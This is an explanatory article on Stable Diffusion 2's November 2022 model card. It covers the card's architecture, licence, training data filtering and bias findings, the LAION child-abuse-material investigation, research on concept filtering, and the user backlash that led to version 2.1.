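# The Stable Diffusion 2 Model Card (Stability AI, November 2022)

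## What was Stable Diffusion 2, and what did its model card say?

Stable Diffusion 2 is a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI, a company that develops generative models and makes many of them publicly downloadable, released it on 24 November 2022. The first Stable Diffusion had come out only that August, a short gap that Meyer (2022) remarked on in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*.

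Stable Diffusion 2 was a family of models. According to Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, it included two text-to-image models, one producing 512 by 512 pixel pictures and the other 768 by 768. It also included an upscaler that enlarges a picture fourfold, a model that changes a picture's content while keeping its depth and layout, and an "inpainting" model that replaces parts of a picture. Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, both from the CompVis research group at LMU Munich, had led the first version. Rombach led the second at Stability AI with Katherine Crowson.

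Stability AI published the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The 768-pixel model, stable-diffusion-2, and the 512-pixel base variant, stable-diffusion-2-base, had separate pages. Each page included a model card, a short document on how the makers built the model, what it is for and where it fails.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card format. Researchers had found that commercial face analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and such errors had been found only after the systems were in use. A model card would be one or two pages long, with nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The central proposal was that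 developers test a model separately on different groups of people, and on combinations such as age with race, and publish the numerical results.

### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion 2 is a latent diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise from a compressed version of it. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) describes the steps. A text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers. The program then generates a block of random noise, and a neural network called a U-Net estimates how to make the block slightly less noisy. The U-Net does this 50 times by default in Stability AI's script. Each time, a mechanism called cross-attention feeds in the numbers from the prompt to steer the image towards the prompt's description. Finally, a decoder expands the denoised block into pixels.

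A 512-by-512-pixel image with three colour values per pixel contains 786,432 numbers. The compressed version, called the "latent", is 64 by 64 with four values at each point, or 16,384 numbers, so the U-Net processes 48 times fewer. That helps the model run on a single graphics processor (GPU), which Stability AI gave as one of its aims. The compression also loses some detail, and the card lists lossy compression among the model's limitations.

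Training uses the same parts. An encoder compresses a real image, the program adds a known amount of noise, and the U-Net, which also receives the image's caption, predicts that noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For the 768-pixel model, the developers changed the target to a weighted combination of noise and image, called the "v-objective". The base card's general description mentions this objective without specifying which model uses it. According to the notes in the code repository, which GitLink mirrors, the base variant is an ordinary noise-predicting model, and its U-Net has 865 million parameters.

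### Authors, licence and permitted uses

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the original card for the base variant, lists Rombach and Esser as the developers. A line at the foot of the page credits the card to Rombach, Esser and David Ha. Neither line names the company.

The licence is the CreativeML Open RAIL++-M, dated the day of the release. Its text, available in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License* (2022), gives everyone a free, worldwide and irrevocable right to copy, alter and redistribute the model, and to run it as an online service for others. Stability AI claims no rights in the pictures. In return, users accept eleven prohibitions and must impose them on anyone to whom they pass the model or a modified version. They may not use it:

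- to break the law
- to exploit or harm minors
- to spread verifiable falsehoods in order to harm others
- to spread personal information that could harm someone
- to defame or harass
- for fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights
- to discriminate against or harm people on the basis of their social behaviour or personality
- to discriminate on the basis of legally protected characteristics
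- to exploit the vulnerabilities of a particular group
- to give medical advice
- to produce information for the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum

The card's list of misuses only partly matches the licence's. The card's eight items are demeaning or dehumanising depictions, discriminatory content, impersonation without consent, sexual content shown to people who have not agreed to see it, mis- and disinformation, egregious violence and gore, sharing copyrighted material against its terms, and sharing altered versions of such material. The licence's list has no item on gore, but it covers medical advice and policing, which the card's list omits. The licence's preamble describes the licence as "informed by the model card", but the binding clause refers only to the licence's own eleven items. Someone who makes lawful but gory pictures therefore misuses the model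 by the card's standard without breaking any specific term of the licence.

There is a sharper conflict over who may use the model. Under "Direct Use", the model card restricts it to "research purposes only", but lists making artworks and use in creative tools as examples of research. The licence has no research-only clause. Stability AI was also about to offer the models through its API and DreamStudio, its image-making application, and promised news on pricing.

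The research-only sentence already appeared in an early card for version 1, which Rombach (2022), in *stable diffusion*, added to the project's code when the licence was still proprietary and limited the weights to research. Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, then replaced those terms with a permissive licence dated 22 August. He stated that commercial use was now allowed, but advised against building products on the weights without further safety measures. The sentence stayed in the card and was carried over to version 2. It is probably a leftover, although the repository for version 2 still describes the weights as "research artifacts", so it may have been meant as advice. Microsoft's model catalogue also repeats it in Stability AI's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-inpainting*, an entry last updated in June 2024.

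The licence changed in one small respect between versions. The version 1 licence required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model, and it allowed the licensor to update the model electronically. RAIL++-M, the version 2 licence, has neither provision, though the licensor can still restrict use that violates the terms.

### Text from older cards

The misuse section is older than Stable Diffusion. According to a note in the card, it came from the card for DALL·E Mini and had already been used for version 1. DALL·E Mini was an open attempt to reproduce OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. Unlike Stable Diffusion, it predicted an image piece by piece, as a language model predicts words. Hugging Face's *DALL·E Mini Model Card* lists the same eight misuses in almost the same wording. Reusing the list causes few problems, because it concerns what people do with pictures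 and hardly depends on how a machine makes them.

The borrowing worked less well for bias. The DALL·E Mini card reported that, in tests, the people in the model's pictures tended to look white, and some pictures put white people in positions of privilege over people of colour. It also recommended filtering problematic output and curating more balanced training data. The Stable Diffusion cards kept the general point about English captions and a white, Western default. The DALL·E Mini findings would not necessarily apply to Stable Diffusion, but Rombach and his co-authors reported none of their own.

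The limitations also follow version 1 closely. The model falls short of perfect photorealism, can't render legible text, and may get faces and people wrong. It struggles with composition, such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere, and does worse in languages other than English. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* describes the training data as unfit for product use without additional safety mechanisms. The version 2 card drops that wording and says the authors filtered the data to "partially mitigate" the problem of adult, violent and sexual content.

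The other difference is that the version 2 card does not mention duplicate images or memorisation. The version 1 card disclosed that the developers had taken no extra steps to remove duplicates and had seen some memorisation of the duplicated images. A reader of the version 2 card cannot tell whether they had fixed the problem. This mattered to Stability AI, which maintained in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a 2023 statement for a US House subcommittee, that its models do not store original works. The version 1 disclosure is in tension with that unqualified claim.

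### Training, evaluation and emissions

The base card covers the training of the whole family, including the 768-pixel model. In the figures below, a step is one update of the network's weights after it processes a batch of images. The last column multiplies the steps by the card's batch size of 2,048 to give the total number of image views, including repeat views of the same image.

| Model | Stage | Steps | Image views |
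|---|---|---|---|
| Base variant | 256 × 256 pixels | 550,000 | 1.13 billion |
| Base variant | 512 × 512 pixels | 850,000 | 1.74 billion |
| 768-pixel model | same dataset, v-objective | 150,000 | 0.31 billion |
| 768-pixel model | 768 × 768 pixels | 140,000 | 0.29 billion |

The 768-pixel model is the base variant with about a fifth more training. The developers also started the depth and inpainting models from the base variant and trained each for another 200,000 steps. They trained the upscaler for 1.25 million steps on ten million large images. They trained the base variant on part of LAION-5B, a public index of over five billion links to captioned web images. They kept only images that passed a pornography filter at a strict setting and scored at least 4.5 on a program that predicts visual appeal.

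The number of image views depends on the batch size, which may be wrong. The card calculates a batch size of 2,048 as 32 × 8 × 2 × 4, where the first two factors are 32 machines with eight A100 GPUs each. The version 1 card has the same product, and there the factor of 2 matches the gradient accumulation setting, which lets each GPU process two portions of data before the weights change. Version 2 lists gradient accumulation as 1 but keeps the factor of 2. Either each GPU processed twice as many images at a time as in version 1, or nobody updated the product and the true batch size was 1,024. In the second case, the first stage used about 560 million image views, not 1.13 billion.

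The emissions table is mistakenly still headed "Stable Diffusion v1", but it lists new figures of 200,000 GPU-hours and 15,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, up from 150,000 hours and 11,250 kilograms for version 1. Both estimates work out at 0.075 kilograms per GPU-hour, so the emissions scale with the hours. Spread over 256 GPUs, 200,000 hours is about 33 days. The card doesn't specify whether those hours cover the base variant alone, the 768-pixel model as well, or all five models. A later copy, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card*, still has the wrong heading and also refers to "Stable Diffusion vw".

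The evaluation section consists of a chart and two lines of explanation. The developers took 10,000 random prompts from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and generated images at eight settings of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. The chart compares the checkpoints with one another. The text gives no scores, and the evaluation lacks separate results for different groups of people, which Mitchell and colleagues had insisted on more than any other part of a model card.

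### The bias warning and later tests

The Stable Diffusion 2 Model Card warns of bias in the model but gives no figures for it. It says that the training images had English descriptions, that communities using other languages were likely to be poorly represented, and that the model often treats white and Western cultures as the default. Prompts in other languages also give significantly worse results than English ones. The card concludes that the model "mirrors and exacerbates biases" to such a degree that viewers need a caution whatever the prompt or its intent.

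*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) compared version 2 with version 1.4 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 on more than 96,000 images. Two of its four authors, Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell, had helped write the DALL·E Mini card, and Mitchell was the first author of the model card proposal. The researchers asked each system for a "photo portrait" of people in 146 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, without naming a gender or an ethnicity, and then measured who appeared.

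One measurement used a program to caption the pictures. Among captions of version 2's pictures that mentioned a gender, 33% mentioned a woman, compared with 38% for version 1.4 and 20% for DALL·E 2. Women held 47% of the actual jobs. A second program, which answered a question about the person's appearance, produced a similar figure for version 2, 31%.

Captioning programs are themselves biased, so Luccioni and colleagues added a test that needed no gender labels on the pictures. They generated 2,040 reference portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and sorted them by visual similarity into 24 clusters. They then matched each occupational portrait to a cluster and counted how many matched clusters where the word "woman" was prominent in the prompts. The results below are percentages, with occupations grouped into fifths by their real share of women.

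| Occupations | Women in the US workforce | Version 1.4 | Version 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Version 2 shows a smaller share of women than the workforce in every row, and about half the real share in the occupations nearest to balance. It underrepresents women even in mostly female occupations, where a model that exaggerated stereotypes in both directions would overrepresent them, so "exacerbates" does not quite describe the pattern. For clusters associated with the word "Black", version 2 is about level with the workforce in the occupations with the fewest Black workers (4.8% against 4.7%) and below it in the rest, with 16.1% against 22.1% in the occupations with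 the most. Cluster shares are a proxy for how viewers would read a picture, and the workforce figures are American, so the direction of the gaps deserves more weight than their exact size.

Version 2 was also somewhat less diverse overall than the version it replaced, possibly because of the stricter filter. OpenAI had found that removing explicit images from DALL·E 2's training data amplified bias, as Luccioni and colleagues point out. But Stability AI also changed the text encoder and retrained the whole model, so comparing the finished models cannot show which change was responsible.

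Wu and colleagues tested the base variant and looked beyond faces. They wrote prompts in sets of three that differed in a single expression, such as "person", "woman" and "man", and started each set from the same random noise. On 418 such sets from one collection of captions, the "person" picture was closer to the "man" picture than to the "woman" picture on all six measures of image similarity. The differences were small. On one measure, where 1 means identical, the "person" picture scored 0.817 for similarity to the "man" picture and 0.797 for similarity to the "woman" picture. In all five collections of prompts, the objects in the "person" pictures were also closer to those in the "man" pictures, including objects that the prompt had not mentioned. So the male default extends to a person's surroundings, which the card does not discuss.

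Both studies used English prompts, so neither tests the warning about other languages. Research on gender and race has continued with newer systems. *BiasIG* (2026) covers eight image models, not including Stable Diffusion 2, and reports that all except the older version 1.5 are fairly balanced by sex but still do badly on racial diversity.

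## How was the training data filtered, and what did the filter achieve?

Stability AI's developers trained Stable Diffusion 2 on a filtered version of LAION-5B, an image dataset that LAION had released in March 2022 with funding from Stability AI and Hugging Face. Katherine Crowson, who co-led version 2, also co-authored the dataset.

### How LAION built the dataset

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for images with alt-text, the short description a website can supply for people who cannot see the picture, and used that text as the caption. This gave about 50 billion images, but alt-text is often advertising copy or a string of keywords and may have little to do with the picture.

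Schuhmann and colleagues discarded mismatched images and captions using CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image and a fitting description get similar embeddings, so the similarity of the embeddings measures how well the image and text match. They dropped English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, out of a maximum of 1. This removed about 90% of the images and left 5.85 billion pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion have English captions, and Stable Diffusion 2 was trained mainly on those.

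Each entry has a link, a caption, the image's dimensions and two scores from 0 to 1. One score is the probability that the image has a watermark. The other, labelled NSFW ("not safe for work"), is the probability that it is pornographic or sexualised. LAION tried to remove illegal material but kept and tagged other offensive images, so that researchers could study them and each user could decide what to exclude.

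The team advised against using the dataset in products or relying on the tags to make a "truly safe" subset. They also encouraged developers to state in their model cards which subsets and tagged images they had used. Stability AI's card partly does this. It names the classifier and the cut-off, but describes the source only as a mostly English subset of LAION-5B.

### From image to score

The pornography filter also uses CLIP, but a larger version, which turns each image into an embedding of 768 numbers. A small neural network, the NSFW classifier, turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1, and the developers drop every image that scores above their chosen cut-off. The classifier needs little compute because it processes only embeddings, not pixels. LAION computed the embeddings for the whole dataset in about a week on 32 GPUs and published them for anyone to reuse.

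To train a classifier, Schuhmann and colleagues searched an older LAION dataset for images whose embeddings were close to keywords in five categories: "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" (explicit drawings in a Japanese style) and "sexy". They added pictures from an art site and an anime site, for a total of about 682,000 images, 40% of them in the last three categories, which count as NSFW. Most of the labels therefore came from CLIP's similarity scores and include its errors. The "sexy" category also covers more than pornography, which may be one reason a strict cut-off removes harmless pictures of people.

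The card gives the cut-off as `punsafe=0.1`. Suppose a landscape scores 0.05, a photograph of someone on a beach scores 0.3, and a pornographic image scores 0.99. Only the landscape stays in the training data. If the scores are probabilities, the filter drops the beach photograph even though it is 70% likely to be harmless. The card calls 0.1 "conservative" in the sense that the developers accepted losing many harmless images to let fewer explicit ones through. Stability AI raised the cut-off to 0.98 for version 2.1, which would have kept the beach photograph and still removed the pornographic image.

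It is unclear whether the scores behave like probabilities. If they do, about 30% of the images that score 0.3 should be explicit, but neither the card nor LAION's description of the classifier reports checking this. A cut-off of 0.1 is strict compared with 0.98, but it does not by itself establish how likely a surviving image is to be explicit.

The aesthetic filter uses another small program built on CLIP to score each picture's looks, and it removes pictures that score below 4.5. The score doesn't depend on whether a picture is explicit, so the landscape in the example would still be dropped if it scored 4.2. For the second stage of the base variant's training, the developers used only images of at least 512 by 512 pixels.

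### The missing numbers

The card does not say how many images the filter removed, how many were left, or how often the classifier was wrong. It refers readers to the LAION-5B paper and the reviewers' discussion of it. The paper has figures on the share of explicit images and the accuracy of a classifier, but neither can substitute for the missing numbers.

Schuhmann and colleagues report that 3% of the images were detected as NSFW, which would be about 175 million in the full dataset. They do not give the cut-off used for that figure. A lower cut-off flags more images, so the share Stability AI removed at 0.1 could be considerably larger than 3%.

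The paper's accuracy figures are for an earlier classifier that worked directly on images. LAION tested it on 1,000 manually checked images from each of the five categories. It caught 96.45% of the explicit images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the harmless ones. LAION then switched to the CLIP-based classifier that the card links to, but the paper gives no equivalent figures for it.

The older error rates may not apply to LAION's tags. A program that wrongly flags 8% of harmless images will flag about 8% of a large collection with hardly any explicit images, but LAION's tags flagged only 3%. The newer classifier may be better, or its cut-off may have been higher. The older test set was also unusual because half of its harmless pictures were drawings, which may be easier to confuse with explicit drawings than ordinary web photographs are.

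The paper's appendix says in general terms that the newer classifier's safety tags filter out almost all unsafe results in LAION's search tool, and that this gives confidence that a model trained on the data will not produce unexpectedly unsafe images. That is hard to reconcile with the main text, which warns that harmful images are likely to get past automated filters.

Even a very good filter misses many explicit images at this scale. If 3% of the English part is explicit, that is about 70 million images, and a filter that caught 99% of them would still miss 700,000, though the aesthetic filter would then remove some of those. This is only an illustration, but it shows why readers would have learned more from an error rate than from the word "conservative".

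The model card does not give the number of images left after filtering, so a reader also cannot work out how often the model was trained on each one, which affects how likely it is to have memorised any.

The card also presents the filter as a partial remedy for violent content, but LAION built the NSFW classifier to detect sexual content. LAION had tagged violence, weapons, racism and other disturbing material with a separate program called Q16, which the card does not mention. The NSFW score also ignores captions, so a harmless picture with a hateful description would pass the filter.

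### Filtering data and checking outputs

Developers can also train a model on unfiltered data and check its output. A safety checker is a separate program that examines each image and blocks those it classifies as explicit. It costs much less than retraining the model, and developers can adjust it at any time. But it doesn't change the model, so it works only as long as someone keeps it running.

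That is practical for a company that hosts a model on its own servers, but much less so for a model that people download, because the users then control the software around it. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, David Thiel said that companies that host their models can restrict prompts and discard bad outputs, which makes problems easier to patch than "just handing out a raw model to the world". Thiel was then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of technology. Filtering the training data is one of the few measures that still has an effect after people download the weights.

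Version 2 depended heavily on its data filter, which was the main technical safeguard in the download. The licence also prohibited certain uses. The last change in the file history of Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-base*, the base variant's page on Hugging Face, is labelled "disable safety checker". It edited the configuration file that lists the model's components, so anyone who loaded the model in the standard way got no check on its output. The history includes no reason for the change.

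Stability AI's own services had more protection, at least by the end of 2023, when a spokesperson told 404 Media that the company intercepted unsafe prompts and outputs on its platform (*Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2023). The spokesperson also said that Stability AI had fine-tuned its models after training "to mitigate residual behaviors". The version 2 card describes no such step, so either the spokesperson meant other models or the card left it out.

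### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory showed that LAION had not removed all the illegal material from its dataset. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Without viewing the images, his team used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection verified matches. The team then widened the search to material that PhotoDNA had missed.

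The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers examined more than 32 million entries and found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, 1,008 of which outside experts confirmed. That is about one suspected instance in every 1.8 million entries of the full dataset. The true number is certainly higher, because around 30% of the links the team checked were already dead and the lists of known images are incomplete. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that there were two to five times as many.

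Thiel told Hendrix that most of the abuse images he found had an NSFW score above 90%. Version 2's cut-off of 0.1 (10%) would have excluded all of those, whereas the earliest models had trained on a broad cross-section of the data that included them. This is good evidence that the filter removed much of the known illegal material. It is weaker evidence about what remained, because the team started with the highest-scoring entries and so was most likely to find abuse images there. The study also gave the "limited accuracy" of such classifiers as one reason for its undercount.

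Stability AI told The Register that its models had trained on a filtered subset of LAION-5B. It would not clarify whether it had known about the illegal images, and did not specify whether any were in that subset. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) quotes the company as saying that its filters "remove unsafe content from reaching the models", a stronger claim than the model card's "partially mitigate".

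The Stanford study was much more critical of version 1.5, which another company, RunwayML, had released. Thiel wanted models based on 1.5 withdrawn where feasible unless they had added safeguards. O'Brien and Hadero reported that newer versions of Stable Diffusion made harmful content much harder to create, but that 1.5 was still the most popular model for explicit imagery. The study linked its popularity to "widespread dissatisfaction from the community" with version 2.0 and its filter. The filter could therefore make version 2 safer without much reducing the total amount of harmful imagery, because people could keep using 1.5.

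LAION took its datasets offline when the study appeared. The Stanford Internet Observatory's summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, recommended that builders of future datasets check images against lists of known abuse material. The NSFW classifier estimates what a picture shows, whereas this check uses fingerprints to identify specific known images. It produces few false alarms but can't find new abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known sample this way if it had consulted a child safety organisation while building the dataset.

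ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that researchers deleted more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images in August 2024. LAION published the cleaned dataset as Re-LAION-5B. The cleaning did not change models already trained on the original dataset.

### Explicit output after filtering

The filter reduced explicit output but did not eliminate it. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier works showing that the version 2 models could still generate sexually explicit images. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier tests that filtering often fails to clean models adequately. These findings do not establish how much less often version 2 produced explicit images than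 version 1, and the phrase "much harder" in O'Brien and Hadero's article is not a measurement.

Several things could explain why some ability survived. The classifier will have missed some explicit images, and mildly suggestive images may have scored below the 0.1 cutoff. The developers used a text encoder that was already trained, and the card does not specify whether its training data was filtered. A model can also combine things it learned separately, so it may be able to produce a type of picture that was never in its training data.

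Creţu and colleagues tested how well filtering can keep a concept out of a model altogether. Child safety organisations have recommended removing pictures of children from any training data that includes adult sexual content, so that a model cannot combine the two. Stable Diffusion 2's developers had tried to remove the sexual content instead. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. They trained image models from scratch on data they had filtered to remove pictures of children, and asked people to judge the results.

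The best of more than 20 automated methods for finding the pictures detected 94% of the children, so it would miss millions in a dataset of billions. The filtered models could still produce the stand-in with only a few more attempts than unfiltered ones, although the children they showed looked older. Creţu and colleagues concluded that current filters of this kind give limited protection when a company keeps the weights private and none when it publishes them. Even if the original filter was perfect, people who have the weights can restore the missing concept by training the model further.

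The exact results do not transfer to Stable Diffusion 2, because the researchers filtered a different concept and used datasets far smaller than LAION-5B. They chose children as the concept to filter partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define, which suggests that version 2's filter had, if anything, a more difficult task. The conclusion about published weights still applies, because it does not depend on the filter's accuracy. Version 2's filter could make explicit images harder to get from the model as released, but it could not control what users later trained the model to produce.

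Filtering can work if it removes enough data. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model that Nichol and colleagues trained without any pictures of people and could not get to produce a person. The filter blocked harmless images of people too, so few users would want such a model. Narrower filters also have side effects. In Creţu and colleagues' tests, models trained without images of children were worse at producing playgrounds and had more trouble showing young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

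Researchers have therefore looked for ways to suppress a concept without discarding the rest of the images that contain it. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists dataset cleaning alongside methods that alter a model after training. Altering a trained model avoids the expense of retraining from scratch. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) names that expense as a drawback of filtering and notes that unsafe concepts often remain afterward.

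*Pristine Models* (2026) instead proposes training on both safe and unsafe images, in a way that encourages the model to separate what it learns from the unsafe ones into a part to keep and a part that developers can remove. In tests on ImageNet and CC12M, two standard image collections, this method suppressed the chosen concepts while preserving the benefits of training on all the data, including image quality and the ability to follow a prompt. A comparison model trained only on safe images, as Stable Diffusion 2 was meant to be, served as the reference for safety, but it lost useful visual information along with the unwanted content.

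## Why did users object, and what did Stability AI change?

Users began complaining on the day of the release. The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) quotes a Reddit user who wrote that Stability AI had "nerfed" the model, which is gamers' slang for deliberately weakening it. Users missed being able to generate explicit images, found that people looked worse in the model's images, and could no longer copy popular artists by naming them in a prompt.

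These problems had different causes, though many people blamed censorship for all of them. The data filter explains the missing explicit images and probably much of the model's trouble depicting people. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and its chief executive at the time, attributed the loss of artists' styles to a new text encoder. Some users liked version 2 and found it better at interpreting prompts and making coherent photographic images.

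### The dispute over explicit images

Mostaque defended the filter on the company's Discord server. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports his argument that an open model cannot include both children and explicit content, so Stability AI had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW". A model that can draw both can combine them into child sexual abuse material, and Stability AI could not block such requests once people had downloaded the weights. The model card describes the filter but does not give this reason.

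One Reddit user called the removal "censorship" and wanted the choice left to the end user. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community that made explicit images with the software, argued that nobody restricts what an artist can draw with a brush. Mostaque replied that none of the critics could explain why anyone should publish a model with both kinds of content. The brush comparison doesn't answer him, because the model, unlike a brush, can make images for people who can't draw.

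He also replied that users could add explicit material themselves by fine-tuning. He compared the model to a pizza base on which people put their own toppings. This weakens his safety argument, since people who want to make abuse images can fine-tune a model too.

Whether fine-tuning met the users' complaint depends on what they wanted to add. DreamBooth, a popular fine-tuning method, can teach a model one subject from five to ten pictures, according to *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, Microsoft's catalogue entry for the later version 2.1. Restoring a whole category of images takes far more data and computing power. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* also doubted that users could afford to retrain the text encoder.

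Unstable Diffusion tried to raise money for an unrestricted model on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. By 21 December 2022 it had collected more than $56,000 from 867 backers, over twice its goal of $25,000, according to *Kickstarter shut down the campaign for AI porn group Unstable Diffusion* (2022). Kickstarter then closed the campaign while revising its rules on AI projects. The campaign had not finished, so the group received nothing and the backers got their money back.

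Artists had campaigned against the project. Kotaku Australia quotes the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, who accused Kickstarter of enabling "blatant theft" and funding a tool for nonconsensual pornography. Game World Observer reports similar criticism from the artist Karla Ortiz.

### Why people came out worse

Stability AI gave its explanation two weeks after the release, in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates* (2022). The new dataset had improved pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

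This is to be expected from a strict cut-off, which removes many more harmless pictures of people than of mountains. The model had fewer examples of bodies, poses and clothing to learn from.

Max Woolf blamed the new text encoder in a post on his blog minimaxir (2022), written before the company disclosed the loss of images of people from the data. He expected some old prompts to stop working because they relied on habits users had developed with the previous encoder. He also thought that version 2 drew hands better than version 1, though he suggested they were still flawed up close. Both changes could have made results worse, and neither Woolf nor Stability AI published a test that varied only one of them.

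### Greg Rutkowski and the new text encoder

Greg Rutkowski is a digital artist known for fantasy scenes. Users of version 1 added his name to prompts so often that it became a shorthand for high quality, whether or not they cared about his work. He told Forbes that a search for his name turned up more AI images than his own work, which he found "terrifying", according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version*. In version 2, his name no longer produced pictures that closely resembled his work.

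Many users suspected that Stability AI had deleted artists' work from the training data. Mostaque denied this, telling The Verge there had been "no specific filtering of artists here". He said the difference came from replacing OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained. OpenAI had not published CLIP's training data, but Mostaque said it had "loads of celebrities and artists" while LAION's did not.

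The U-Net receives a prompt only as the numbers the encoder produces from it. Those numbers may carry a good deal of information about an artist's style if the encoder was trained on many similar pictures paired with the artist's name, but they carry little if the name was rare in that training. The name can therefore lose most of its effect even if the artist's pictures remain in the U-Net's training data.

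The Algorithmic Bridge says instead that Stability AI kept the pictures but removed famous modern artists' names from the labels, so that no artist's name worked any more. It offers no evidence that the names were removed. In Woolf's tests, the prompt "cyberpunk forest by Salvador Dali" still produced pictures in a style he recognised as Dalí's, which counts against the claim that no artist's name worked. Mostaque's explanation better fits a model that had lost some artists and kept others.

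It is unclear why the company changed encoders. When The Verge asked Mostaque whether he wanted to avoid lawsuits, he did not answer. Meyer considered it "a reasonable assumption" that the changes affecting artists and celebrities had a legal motive. Mostaque said the reason was that public training data would give the company more control and might later let artists opt out. The company could have had those aims and also wanted to reduce legal risk.

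### Better results from new prompts

Some users got much better pictures from version 2 by changing how they wrote prompts. The most useful technique was the negative prompt, a second text describing what the picture should not contain. In *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*, Willison (2022) wrote that the technique worked "incredibly well", while the Rutkowski trick had stopped working.

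At each denoising step, the U-Net estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with the negative prompt. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

final estimate = negative + guidance scale × (prompt − negative)

Woolf used a guidance scale of 7.5. At that scale, a value that is 0.2 with the negative prompt and 0.3 with the ordinary prompt becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1, or 0.95. This pushes the picture towards the prompt and away from the unwanted features. If the user gives no negative prompt, the program uses an empty one.

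Woolf tested the base variant on seven subjects, including a hamburger, an avocado-shaped armchair and Taylor Swift as president. He started each set of pictures from the same random noise and paired different additions to the prompt with different negative prompts. One negative prompt was "ugly, boring, bad anatomy", and another used an artificial word he had trained on deliberately bad pictures.

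The negative prompts usually gave clearer and more detailed pictures, and the artificial word often worked best. Phrases that users had long added to ordinary prompts, such as "sharp focus" and "8K resolution", sometimes made pictures worse, spoiling the armchair and removing Dalí's style from the forest. Negative prompts failed on a cartoon hedgehog with human teeth because they removed the teeth.

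Woolf's results show that better prompts recovered some quality, but he judged the pictures by eye and did not run the same prompts on version 1.5, so they do not show whether version 2 had caught up with it. New prompts could also do little about what the model had never learned, so they were a better remedy for the change of encoder than for missing training images.

### Version 2.1

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December 2022, 13 days after version 2.0. The company said it had listened to users and made the filter less aggressive. It promised better anatomy and hands and a wider range of art styles, and said many old prompts would work again.

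The developers raised the filter's cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98 and trained the existing models further. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, a copy of the card adapted for Apple hardware, gives the number of extra training steps. They trained the base variant for 220,000 more steps, all at the new cut-off. They trained the 768-pixel model for another 55,000 steps at the old cut-off, then 155,000 at the new one. The totals below include the training for version 2.0.

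| Version 2.1 model | Steps at 0.1 | Steps at 0.98 | Share at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base variant | 1,400,000 | 220,000 | 14% |
| 768-pixel model | 1,745,000 | 155,000 | 8% |

Most of version 2.1's training therefore used the strictly filtered data. The extra training was still far more than most hobbyists could do. The base variant's 220,000 steps, at the card's batch size of 2,048, processed about 450 million images, counting repeats, or half that if the true batch size was 1,024. Mostaque's advice to add missing content by fine-tuning was realistic for one face or one style, but much less so for fixing human anatomy in general.

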